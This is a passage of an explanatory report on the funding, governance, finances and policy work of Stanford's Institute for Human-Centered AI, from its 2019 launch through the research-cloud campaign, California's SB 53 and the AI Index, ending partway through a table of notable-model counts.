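# Donor funding and the 2019 launch of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

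## The launch in March 2019 and the reported goal of $1 billion

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research institute at Stanford University in California. It opened on March 18, 2019, under two directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy. HAI draws its researchers from all seven of Stanford's schools, including engineering, law, medicine and business, and belongs to no single department. Its aim is "human-centered AI", by which it means AI that is inspired by human intelligence, developed with attention to its effect on people, and designed to add to what people can do rather than replace them. The institute awards research grants, appoints fellows, teaches executives and lawmakers, and works on AI policy. Private donors have paid for much of this work. Gifts made up 84% of the income in its first annual accounts,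 which appear in Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021). News outlets reported at the launch that Stanford hoped to raise $1 billion or more for the institute, but the university did not include that figure in its own announcement.

### The founders

Li owes much of her reputation to ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), she and Etchemendy credited it with showing how much large datasets could improve neural networks, the programs that learn patterns from examples and underlie most of today's AI. She directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. She then spent two years as chief scientist for AI in Google's cloud business and returned to Stanford in 2018, according to Synced's *Fei-Fei Li Named Co-Director of Stanford’s New Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018).

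Etchemendy is a philosopher and mathematical logician. He was Stanford's provost, in charge of its academic work and budget, until 2017. His public claims for the institute were fairly modest. "We're not going to be able to control every use of AI," he said two months after the launch, in Times Higher Education's *Stanford aims to keep its brainchild AI on straight and narrow* (2019). He hoped to "nudge" the technology in a better direction.

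The two directors traced the institute to a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016, when Etchemendy was buying the house behind hers. Li told him that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. As provost he had encouraged humanists to use new technology, and she wanted philosophers, historians and social scientists to influence AI as well. They told this story in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), the day before the launch. The title refers to the gate Etchemendy later built in the fence between their yards. In 2017 Li took the idea to Stanford's new president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, and recruited two fellow computer scientists, James Landay and Christopher Manning. Stanford University's *‘Big steps ahead’ for Stanford HAI* later counted both men among HAI's four founders.

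Jon Levin, dean of Stanford's business school, remembered more people being involved. In Stanford HAI's *HAI at Age 2* (2021), he described evening tea with Li, a dinner in Chennai with the philanthropist Bob King, and then dinners that King and a Stanford trustee, Steve Denning, hosted for professors and for leaders from industry and government. King and Denning both sat on HAI's advisory council at the launch. Levin's account is compatible with the driveway story, but in it King and Denning were involved while the institute was still an idea. Li and Etchemendy's essay mentioned neither man.

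### From planning exercise to institute

The idea became university policy through a long-range planning exercise that Tessier-Lavigne and the new provost, Persis Drell, began in April 2017. Students, staff, faculty and alumni submitted 2,808 ideas, which four steering groups with 108 members turned into 37 white papers. In May 2018 Tessier-Lavigne presented the resulting initiatives, which included human-centered AI and data science (Stanford University, *Stanford president outlines initiatives emerging from long-range planning process*, 2018). He called the presentation a "vision, not a detailed plan." Design teams would work out the details over the next academic year, and fundraising plans would follow once the university's Executive Cabinet had accepted their work.

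In the university's launch announcement, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Amy Adams presented the collaboration as a result of this planning process. But the founders' dates place Li and Etchemendy's driveway conversation in the year before the planning began, so it seems more likely that the planning gave official standing to an idea that already had sponsors.

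Li and Etchemendy announced an initiative "to create an institute" on October 18, 2018. Stanford had already awarded a first round of seed grants, which are small awards for starting research. Levin said the round was partly meant to find out which professors cared about the subject. Stanford received close to a hundred proposals and chose winners from all seven of its schools, and the business school helped to pay. Synced reported 25 funded projects, including an autism therapy that runs on Google Glass and a study of how to correct gender and ethnic bias in algorithms. Stanford HAI's accounts list $1.2 million for the 2018 seed grants, or about $48,000 a project if those 25 were the whole round.

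HAI's leaders presented their plans to Stanford's trustees in December 2018. The following month, in Stanford University's *Design teams shift their focus to developing recommendations* (2019), Drell described how the university would pay for the initiatives. She called the university's vision "a strategic plan, not a fundraising campaign." Money would come from redirected spending, school and unit budgets, central funds, and fundraising.

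### The symposium and the three principles

The institute launched with a day-long symposium at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where Bill Gates gave the keynote. Gates compared AI's promise and danger to those of nuclear technology, and said that governments see less of AI's development because universities and companies do most of the work. The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019) covered his remarks at length. Most of his examples came from global health, where he expected machine learning to find cheap treatments by analyzing large, complex datasets.

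Gavin Newsom, California's new governor, gave the closing speech. He talked about jobs, especially in trucking and warehousing in Imperial County, where he thought automation might do the most damage. "There is an empathy gap, dare I say, in technology," he said, according to an article on Stanford HAI's own site. Other speakers included Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google. Henry Kissinger was in the audience.

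Li and Etchemendy built the program around three principles, which they had set out the day before in Stanford HAI's founding essay. The key words spell the institute's initials:

- **H**uman impact: researchers must study and forecast what AI does to people, and guide its development in that light.
- **A**ugment: applications should extend human capabilities and not replace humans.
- **I**ntelligence: the field must develop intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence."

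The wording had changed slightly since October, when Stanford HAI's announcement of the initiative described AI's ultimate purpose as "to enhance our humanity, not diminish or replace it." That standard is hard to apply to any particular product. The March version is about applications and capabilities, so one can ask whether a given system meets it. The list still contains some tension, since a machine with the flexibility of a human mind would also be better at doing a human's job.

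At the launch symposium, panelist Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University called "augmentation" a positive buzzword that often fails to describe what happens between people and machines, which may be closer to collaboration or even competition. Russ Altman, an associate director of HAI, also had doubts about "collaboration" because the word implies equality, whereas designers build AI systems to put human welfare first. The Gradient reported both remarks in *Stanford's Human-Centered AI Launch Symposium*.

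### What Stanford promised

Adams mixed things that HAI already had with things that Stanford planned to add. The institute opened with 200 participating faculty members. They were already professors at Stanford, so the number tells us about interest on campus and not about new jobs. The new jobs were a separate promise: at least 20 faculty hires, 10 of them junior fellows, in fields from the humanities to engineering and medicine. HAI would make these appointments together with schools and departments. (On launch day the technology site SiliconANGLE reported them as about 20 in-house research fellows.)

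HAI would share a planned 200,000-square-foot building with a new Data Science Institute, but Adams gave neither a cost nor an opening date for it. She wrote that HAI had already supported roughly 55 research teams, while Li and Etchemendy put the number of projects at roughly 50. The work included an algorithm for placing refugees where they are likely to settle well, a system for improving intensive care in hospitals, and a study of how self-driving cars will affect society. The directors promised a course for executives and a "Congressional Bootcamp" that summer. Fellowships in ethics, journalism and international security were to start in the fall.

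In the announcement, Adams listed a "Center for AI Safety" among HAI's partners. This was a Stanford center, which Stanford HAI's first annual report lists as the "Center on AI Safety" among HAI's own centers and labs. The San Francisco nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety is a separate organization, founded later.

### Where the $1 billion figure comes from

In the launch announcement, Tessier-Lavigne thanked the supporters "who are providing foundational funding for the institute." Neither he nor Adams stated an amount, and Li and Etchemendy did not state one in their essay either.

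The $1 billion figure traces back to Elizabeth Dwoskin's Washington Post article on the launch, *Stanford helped pioneer artificial intelligence*, which HAI listed on its event page, Stanford HAI's *2019 HAI Symposium* (2019). The trade publication Higher Ed Dive, citing the Post, reported that the university hoped to raise more than $1 billion to support research, hold academic events, buy computing power and attract talent. Fierce Network's *Stanford aims to soften AI's impact with new institute* also drew on the Post, but gave the goal as $1 billion, without "more than", for grants and for hiring people away from private companies. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford launches ambitious new AI institute co-led by former Google exec* (2019) said Stanford was "reportedly" seeking more than $1 billion, but did not name the source of that report.

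Two of these three articles rely on the Post and the other names no source, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. None of them includes the name of an official who stated the goal, the number of years Stanford allowed itself to reach it, or any amount donors had already promised. They support the claim that newspapers reported a goal of about $1 billion, but not the stronger claim that Stanford announced one.

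It is also unclear what would have counted toward the total. In Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (October 2019), Etchemendy wrote that HAI needed "significant financial support" and was seeking it from federal research funding, foundations, individual philanthropy, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants. He did not give a total. If the billion included federal grants and research contracts with companies, it would have been much easier to reach than a billion dollars in gifts. It is also unclear whether the total included the building, which Higher Ed Dive's list of uses leaves out.

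### How gifts, fees and grants pay for an institute

The kinds of money that pay for a university institute differ mostly in how soon, and how freely, its directors can spend them.

An expendable gift is the simplest kind because the institute can spend it directly. *Support HAI*, a later appeal to donors by Stanford HAI, lists $100,000 as the cost of one seed grant project. Some gifts are restricted to a specific purpose, but Stanford HAI tells donors that it depends on unrestricted gifts to respond to new opportunities.

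Stanford invests an endowed gift, keeps the principal and releases a payout each year. The payout is about 5% for the university as a whole, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Endowment* (2025), and donors have tied more than three quarters of the endowment to specific purposes. Endowing a faculty position at HAI takes at least $6 million, which at 5% yields about $300,000 a year. HAI also wants $30 million to endow its seed grants permanently. That would yield about $1.5 million a year, between the $1.2 million it spent on the 2018 round and the $1.8 million it spent on the 2019 round.

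In a later brochure, Stanford HAI offers founding corporate members a three-year term at "a $5M annual membership." Each member gets a yearly fund of $1,155,000 for research and other activities at Stanford that match its own priorities. Companies also give in kind, such as cloud credits for computing time on the donor's machines.

Sponsored research is money that a government agency, foundation or company provides for a particular project, usually under a contract or grant agreement. According to Stanford University, it accounts for 16% of the university's overall 2025–26 budget, compared with 7% for expendable gifts.

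How much HAI could spend each year from $1 billion would depend heavily on the mix of endowment and expendable gifts. If it were all endowment, HAI would have around $50 million a year indefinitely, while expendable gifts spent over ten years would provide $100 million a year until they ran out.

A fundraising goal is also only the first of three stages, followed by pledges and then money received. It is the amount a university hopes to raise, and it does not oblige any donor to give. A pledge is a donor's promise to pay, often in installments over several years. Stanford University reports pledges receivable in a separate note in its annual accounts. The university can pay salaries only with money it has received.

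The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had set the same $1 billion target for its new college of computing a few months before HAI opened. The college's lead gift, $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, was publicly known, and the college has since reached its goal, according to MIT's *Can a $350 Million Gift Change AI’s Trajectory?* (2026). Stanford's launch announcement named no lead gift for HAI and gave no running total.

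## Who gave, who advised, and what the accounts show

Stanford's launch announcement did not name the donors behind HAI's "foundational funding", but several of their names soon appeared on HAI posts and grant programs. In March 2025, Stanford University's directory *Endowed Positions at Stanford* (2025) had seven entries for HAI, endowed by three couples and one foundation. The directory does not give the amount or date of any gift, and HAI's annual reports do not give the amounts for these posts either.

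### Donors behind the named posts and grants

The institute's top job is named after Steve Denning, the trustee who hosted some of the early dinners about it, and his wife Roberta. Li and Etchemendy already signed themselves "Denning Co-Directors" in Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022). The Dennings also supported the seed grants in the program's early years. Dalio Philanthropies, the giving organization of hedge fund founder Ray Dalio and his family, then took over and had supported the grants for four years by the time of Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

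Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo, and his wife Akiko Yamazaki endowed a professorship held by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who joined HAI in February 2020 and started its Digital Economy Lab. Ram Shriram, an early investor in Google, and his wife Vijay endowed two fellowships for assistant professors. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, named after the German businessman behind the supermarket chain Lidl, paid for another professorship. That chair was still empty in March 2025. It later went to Yejin Choi, a language researcher who came from the chip company NVIDIA, according to an HAI announcement on Business Wire.

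HAI's current $6 million minimum for a faculty endowment is a poor guide to what these donors paid. The minimum may have been different in the past, and HAI now offers matching funds for senior posts, so a donor may not have to cover the whole cost. HAI's website may once have had a better record. HAI wrote in its 2020–21 report that the site listed contributions made before August 31, 2021, and that it would update the list every year under its fundraising policy. The pages thanking donors in the next three reports do not repeat that notice.

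More is known about the gift from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Michelle Yee, because HAI publishes what it awards in their name. The Hoffman-Yee grants began in August 2020 and go to large teams from several disciplines. Each of the first six teams received $500,000. After the teams presented their results a year later, HAI chose four to receive another $500,000 to $1 million a year for two years. The 2022 group initially shared $2.75 million, and HAI again reserved larger sums for the most successful projects.

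Hoffman-Yee awards from fiscal 2021 through fiscal 2025 total $20.8 million. (HAI's financial year ends in August, so fiscal 2021 is the academic year 2020–21.) That total is the best public indication of the gift's size, but Hoffman and Yee may have given more than HAI has awarded so far, or HAI may have added its own money.

### Companies and cloud credits

Stanford HAI's first annual report listed IBM and Amazon Web Services among the institute's founding corporate members. A year later, Jeff Dean wrote that Google researchers were taking part in the founding members program, and a Wells Fargo executive praised HAI's corporate program.

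The fullest list of companies is in HAI's 2022–23 report, which names Accenture, Google, IBM, McKinsey, PepsiCo, SCBx (a Thai financial group) and Wells Fargo as its industry funders. In the same report, HAI's leaders welcomed five new corporate members, including the luxury group LVMH and the software company SAP. LVMH and SAP are not on the list of funders, possibly because they joined too late in the year to have paid. AWS is not on the list either.

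HAI passes part of the corporate money on to Stanford researchers. It distributed almost $1.5 million this way in 2021–22, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022), and allocated $4.5 million to more than 35 collaborations in 2022–23. In 2024–25 its affiliate program funded more than 50 new projects, in areas including insurance, marketing and financial technology.

The latest figure for industry money is much larger. The summary page of Stanford HAI's 2024–25 report gives two sums, $12.8 million and $22 million. One is research funding distributed to faculty, and the other is money "secured" through industry programs. The accounts at the back list $12.8 million as money given to Stanford researchers, so the $22 million should be the industry figure. That amount is plausible, since four founding members paying the brochure price of $5 million a year would bring in $20 million.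 But "secured" may include later years of multi-year agreements, so HAI may not have received all of it in 2024–25.

Cloud companies also gave computing time. HAI awarded about $11.3 million in cloud credits between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2025, starting with $2 million from AWS. Google joined in 2020–21, when 36 professors shared $2 million of its credits, up to $100,000 each. Microsoft followed in 2021–22 with a smaller program, and demand that year was the highest HAI had seen. The credits then fell from $3.2 million in fiscal 2022 to $373,050 in fiscal 2025. HAI can't use credits to pay salaries, and a dollar of credit is worth only what the researcher would otherwise have spent on computing.

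### The advisory council

The council in HAI's 2020 report had 26 members, counting Hoffman as chair. Most had made their careers in technology or investment:

- **Investors and philanthropists:** Jim Breyer, Steve Denning, Mellody Hobson, Reid Hoffman, Bob King, Heidi Roizen, Stephen Schwarzman, Neil Shen and Ram Shriram.
- **Current or former technology executives:** Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott of Microsoft, Mike Schroepfer of Facebook, Eric Schmidt (Google), Samuel Palmisano (IBM), Marissa Mayer, Srinija Srinivasan and Jerry Yang (all Yahoo), Vishal Sikka (Infosys) and Songyee Yoon of the games company NCSoft.
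- **Others:** John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of California's supreme court; Kenneth Chenault, the former head of American Express; James Manyika of McKinsey; Susan Liautaud, who writes on ethics; and Mary Kay Henry, president of the Service Employees International Union.

Henry was the only union leader on the council. Her presence mattered because HAI had promised to study how AI affects people's work, and the other members were much closer to employers than to employees. Schwarzman, another member, was the lead donor to MIT's rival college.

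Four of the 26 share a name with an HAI post or grant: Hoffman, Denning, Yang and Shriram. Others may have given without having anything named after them. Ties to corporate funders widen the overlap. Hennessy chaired Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Shriram sat on its board. Hoffman was a director of Microsoft, which later gave cloud credits.

The order of events does not show that anyone bought a seat on the council. Hoffman was already chairing it at the launch, more than a year before the first Hoffman-Yee grants, though he could have promised the money earlier. The council's formal role is to advise, and Stanford HAI says no outside entity sets its research agenda.

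Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) still lists Hoffman as chair, with Denning and Srinivasan as vice chairs. In May 2026 Stanford announced that Hennessy and Li would lead the council together.

### Six years of income and spending

Stanford HAI's *HAI Annual Reports* page links to six reports, from 2019–20 to 2024–25, and each contains a short statement of income and spending. The table combines them, in millions of dollars. Some rows and columns are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

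| Fiscal year | Gifts and other income | Endowment payout | Sponsored research | Cloud credits | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14.9 | 0.8 | – | 2.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| 2021 | 24.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 29.7 | 19.8 |
| 2022 | 56.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 64.9 | 29.3 |
| 2023 | 64.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | – | 77.0 | 20.8 |
| 2024 | 31.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | – | 39.1 | 30.7 |
| 2025 | 30.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 | – | 36.2 | 34.5 |
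| **Total** | **223.5** | **23.1** | **11.0** | **7.2** | **264.7** | **145.0** |

The 2022 spending figure here differs from the $27.3 million HAI printed. The items HAI listed add up to $29.3 million, but it left a $2 million facilities upgrade out of the total. In fiscal 2023, HAI stopped listing cloud credits as a separate kind of income, although it kept awarding them. It may have moved them into "gifts and other income".

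Sponsored research, where most federal grants would appear, brought in only 4% of the total, compared with 16% of Stanford's budget. HAI has relied on gifts and company money to a degree that is unusual at the university. Some professors with HAI seed grants later won outside grants, but that money may not pass through HAI's accounts. By HAI's count, about $12 million in seed grants had attracted more than $25 million in outside funding by 2024, though good researchers would have won some of that money anyway.

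HAI took in about $120 million more than it spent over the six years, with roughly $92 million of that coming in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The statements don't include a balance sheet, so it's hard to tell where the money went. Some donors may have paid several years' support at once, which HAI would record when it arrived and spend later. HAI may also have moved part of the surplus into its endowment or set it aside for hiring. By fiscal 2025, the annual surplus had fallen to $1.7 million.

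HAI spent $34.5 million in 2025, including $12.6 million on research and $10.5 million on operations. Operations had cost $2.2 million in 2020, but the categories changed between those years. In the 2022 accounts, for instance, "operations" included those of the Digital Economy Lab and of a center for the study of language, so part of the increase may come from the cost of running research centers rather than from higher overhead.

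HAI's grants have reached all seven of Stanford's schools, in very unequal amounts. Of the roughly $40 million it distributed between 2018 and 2023, the School of Engineering received $16.3 million, Humanities and Sciences $10 million and Medicine $8.8 million. Law, education, business and sustainability shared about $5 million. Humanities and Sciences also includes departments such as physics and statistics, so its $10 million does not measure what went to philosophers and historians.

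### Estimating the endowment

HAI does not publish the size of its endowment, but the payout allows a rough estimate. If Stanford releases 5% a year, the $4.6 million payout in fiscal 2025 implies an endowment of about $92 million (4.62 ÷ 0.05). A 4.5% rate would imply $103 million, and a 5.5% rate would imply $84 million. At 5%, a $1 billion endowment would pay $50 million a year, more than HAI has ever spent in a year. HAI would need an endowment of about $690 million to cover its whole 2025 budget from payouts alone.

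By the same method, the fiscal 2023 payout of $9.0 million would imply an endowment of $181 million, and the next year's $4.5 million would imply $90 million. HAI is unlikely to have lost half its endowment in a year and reported nothing about it. More likely, the 2023 figure included payouts that had built up earlier, perhaps from funds for posts that were still empty. If so, a single year's payout can be misleading, and the estimate of $92 million rests mainly on the agreement between 2024 and 2025.

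The accounts also omit some gifts. In its reports for fiscal 2021 through 2024, HAI notes that income "does not include increases in endowment principal," so when a donor endows a professorship, only the yearly payout appears as income. The "gifts and other income" line probably also includes company membership fees, which HAI does not list separately and which would overstate donations. If HAI received the full $22 million from industry in fiscal 2025, companies could have supplied more than two-thirds of the $30.3 million on that line.

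Adding the estimated endowment to six years of gifts and other income gives about $316 million, a little under a third of $1 billion. This total is not a reliable measure of donations because it includes company fees and investment growth, and it would count money twice if HAI moved some of its surplus into the endowment. It also leaves out unpaid pledges and probably any founding gifts that arrived before September 2019. The published accounts don't show that HAI reached $1 billion, but they can't rule out that donors have promised much more than they have paid.

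### Hiring, the building and the merger

At the launch Stanford promised at least 20 faculty hires, 10 of them junior fellows. By 2024 HAI's reports listed three assistant professors with HAI fellowships: Johannes Eichstaedt in psychology, Hariharan Subramonyam in education and Shriti Raj in medicine. Brynjolfsson and Choi are clear cases of senior hires from outside, which brings the total to five. Alex Pentland, whom HAI appointed as a fellow in 2023–24 while he was still running a laboratory at MIT, may be a sixth.

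HAI has many more than five senior fellows, but several of them, such as the computer scientist Percy Liang and the law professor Daniel Ho, already worked at Stanford. HAI might also have helped departments hire people whom its reports do not identify as HAI appointments, so five is a minimum. Even so, the known appointments fall well short of 20. Cost may be part of the reason. For each new professor, HAI asks donors for $2 million in start-up funding on top of the $6 million endowment. Ten senior hires would therefore cost $80 million, nearly as much as the whole estimated endowment, although matching funds would reduce what donors had to pay.

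HAI was to share a 200,000-square-foot building with data science, but its annual reports do not list the building among its achievements. HAI instead remodeled part of the Gates Computer Science Building during the pandemic. Li and Etchemendy called this space, which occupies the ground floor, the institute's "first home". The accounts include a $2 million reserve for building renovations in fiscal 2021 and the $2 million facilities upgrade in fiscal 2022, a small project compared with the one Stanford described in 2019. HAI still used the Gates address in its 2023 report.

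HAI's leaders announced in their 2024–25 report that HAI would merge with Stanford Data Science, which they called the most significant structural change since HAI's founding. Stanford confirmed the plan on May 4, 2026, in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). The combined institute keeps the HAI name. Landay leads it alone as Denning Director, according to Stanford University (2026). The Dennings' name was first attached to a shared directorship. Li became co-chair of the advisory council. She is also special advisor on AI to Stanford's president, according to Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford*. The president is now Jon Levin, the former business school dean who had been at the early dinners.

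In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Landay, Li and Hennessy explained the merger as a way to do "team science at scale". They are betting that a university's openness can still influence a field in which companies have far more money. During 2024–25, HAI had already absorbed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which dates from 1963. Accounts for the enlarged institute would also include Data Science's budget, so they would not be directly comparable with the six years in the table.

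## The policy programs and the AI Index

HAI's first accounts, for 2019–20, list only $153,212 for policy programs and research dissemination, about 1.6% of the year's spending. That figure may leave out staff time that HAI recorded under operations, and letters, articles and meetings cost little. That year, Li and Etchemendy were also campaigning for a national research cloud, a shared pool of computing power and data for university researchers. The plan was later called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Stanford HAI's 2023 annual report listed the campaign among the institute's "breakthrough accomplishments."

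### The campaign for a research cloud

The cloud began as half a sentence in the part about research in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI*, published in October 2019. In it, Li and Etchemendy asked the federal government to invest at least $120 billion in AI over ten years. Each year, $7 billion would go to research, $3 billion to education and $2 billion to entrepreneurs.

Five months later they made a request that was much easier to grant, for a task force from government, universities and industry to set up the cloud. They argued in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020) that academic researchers lacked both computing power and data. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena, and few academic projects could afford that. Companies and government agencies held most of the large datasets. The cloud would offer affordable computing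 and secure access to government data, such as Medicare records. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), Etchemendy gave the example of a college in a state like Kansas, where "there's no way for you to do this research now."

HAI had also persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a letter to the president and Congress. Accounts differ on whether it was sent. In March 2020 Li and Etchemendy wrote that they were holding the letter back because university leaders were busy with the pandemic. But *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the letter as submitted, and VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) also treated it as sent. The universities most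 likely sent it between late March and the end of June.

VentureBeat credited Li and Etchemendy with being the first to propose the cloud. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* calls them "one of the first," which is a safer claim because other groups were working on the same legislation. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists agree on research priorities, had published a 20-year roadmap for AI research in August 2019. The consortium and its parent organization gave "significant input" to the policymakers drafting the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, according to Wright (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, a post on the consortium's own blog. Li had also helped organize the workshops for that roadmap, so she probably had influence through more than one organization.

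Amazon Web Services, Google and Mozilla also backed the bill, and critics later argued that the NAIRR would mostly benefit large technology companies. Li and Etchemendy had asked for a task force in March 2020. Congress authorized it on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense act, as Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud* recounts. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* calls the institute's initiative "successful", but it's hard to tell how much HAI contributed to the authorization because several large companies and a bipartisan group of lawmakers wanted the same thing.

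### From task force to operations center

The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) is the best official evidence of HAI's involvement in designing the NAIRR. It lists Li, HAI's co-director, as one of the task force's 12 members. The others included Andrew Moore of Google, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and four federal officials.

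HAI staff also contributed from outside the task force. In fall 2021 they published a white paper with Stanford Law School, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, which grew out of a course called "Creating a National Research Cloud." Its authors included the law professor Daniel Ho and Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director and now its executive director. The task force had already been working for months, so the paper could influence the design of the NAIRR but not the decision to plan one. In July 2022 HAI sent comments on the task force's interim report. The final plan put the NAIRR's cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

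Supporters in Congress then wrote the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. Axios (2024) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 and the House Science Committee did so that September. The bill did not become law, and its sponsors had to start again in the next Congress. The House Science Committee approved the new version 29 to 0 in June 2026, but LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed no further action by early September. A bipartisan group of senators also reintroduced their version in 2026.

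In its 2022–23 report, HAI claimed a "pivotal role" in advancing this bill. Advancing a bill does not mean passing it, and the committee votes don't show whose arguments persuaded the members. In the same report, HAI's leaders celebrated bringing the NAIRR "to fruition", but the reporting year ended in August 2023, before the resource had served any researchers.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a two-year pilot in January 2024 without waiting for Congress. Participating companies included NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). According to NSF, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counted about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. At least geographically, the pilot has reached the kind of colleges Etchemendy had in mind.

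On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent operations center for the NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years for the center, and Stanford has no part in its leadership. Michael Norman and Dan Stanzione had represented the two organizations' universities, UC San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin, on the 2021 task force.

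The award comes to $7 million a year, while the task force's plan would have cost over $400 million a year. The two sums cover different things, since the award pays for a center that will run the NAIRR's website, train users and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply computing. Still, the comparison suggests that the United States has built a much smaller resource than the task force wanted. The program also depends on NSF's decision to continue it. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, noted that the pilot still lacked permanent status when the senators reintroduced their bill, and the operations center doesn't establish the program in law.

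### Training officials

HAI promised a boot camp for Congress at its launch and counts the 2025 camp as its fifth, so it must have skipped two of the seven summers from 2019 to 2025. The camps bring congressional staff to Stanford, where faculty teach them about AI. HAI's reports list 26 staffers in 2022 and 28 in 2023. In 2025, 43 faculty members and scholars helped teach 25 staffers. The number of places has barely changed, while AI has become a much bigger subject in Washington. Demand did not limit the camp's size in 2023, when more than 140 people applied, or about five for each place.

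Online courses reach far more people. More than 8,000 registered for HAI's 2022 training series for federal employees, though some may not have finished it. HAI later worked with the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to teach federal, state and local officials. In 2024–25, another 1,234 officials from 80 countries took a free course on the government learning site Apolitical. The same year, 44 California state staffers attended a one-day camp on campus.

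All of these figures measure attendance, not whether staffers later wrote better bills or asked better questions at hearings. Staffers who apply to an AI boot camp also probably care about AI already. HAI's student fellowships lead more directly to legislation. In the summer of 2025, HAI placed eight students in Washington. One of them, Alberto Tono, drafted bills for Senator Todd Young of Indiana, and another looked for ways the Senate Appropriations Committee could use AI.

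### The California report and SB 53

HAI's influence on state law is easier to trace. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, who had spoken at HAI's launch, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. He asked a group of experts to study the question instead. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the former judge on HAI's first advisory council. Researchers from HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which evaluates large AI models, also worked on the study.

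The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It favored making developers disclose more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, collecting incident reports and encouraging outside evaluation. HAI describes the report as a "reference point" for the debates that led to SB 53, the state's first major law on the most advanced AI models.

The timeline supports that description. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the report came out, he expanded the bill and credited the working group's recommendations. The law has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require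 independent audits, although the working group had stressed the value of outside evaluation. Because Newsom had requested the report, it had an audience in Sacramento that a university white paper would not normally have.

### Who makes the AI Index

The AI Index is HAI's best-known publication, an annual collection of statistics on AI research, business, policy and public opinion. It started in 2017 as a project of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford program whose panels of experts report on AI every five years. HAI now runs both the Index and the study. The Index's December 2018 edition carried the name of the Human-Centered AI Initiative, so the transfer had begun before the institute opened.

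By September 2025, people had downloaded that year's AI Index 114,497 times, and HAI counted 440 news stories about it in its first week. Staff also presented it to policymakers in Sacramento and to executives at JPMorgan Chase.

An 18-person steering committee oversees the Index. Its chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, work outside Stanford, and Gil co-led the consortium's 2019 roadmap. Seven members, including HAI's Landay and Wald, have Stanford posts. Five, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, list a company among their affiliations. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* and jc-aiwiki, two sets of online notes on the 2026 edition, list the same six funders: Google, OpenAI, NSF, Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the IT company Infosys.

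Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* calls the Index "independent" in its introduction, and also warns that organizations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data. That warning applies to some of the Index's own suppliers. A small staff at Stanford writes the report, but most of the numbers come from outside sources such as LinkedIn, GitHub, the consulting firm McKinsey and the research group Epoch AI. Business Data Solutions makes the useful criticism that the Index's figures on how many organizations use AI typically come from McKinsey's survey, not one by Stanford. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and has also been an HAI corporate member. None of this shows that anyone has altered a number, but readers should still check who collected a statistic that carries Stanford's name.

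### Counting notable models

One of the Index's most quoted indicators is the number of "notable" AI models each country produces. Epoch AI keeps the list and adds a model by hand if, for instance, it advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. The Index credits a country with a model if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model whose paper has authors in two countries counts once for each.

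Comparing the two versions of the 2026 edition can show how stable the count is. The first version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), uses Epoch's list as of February 12, and the revised version uses the list from April 22.

| Notable models released in 2025 | February list | April list |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
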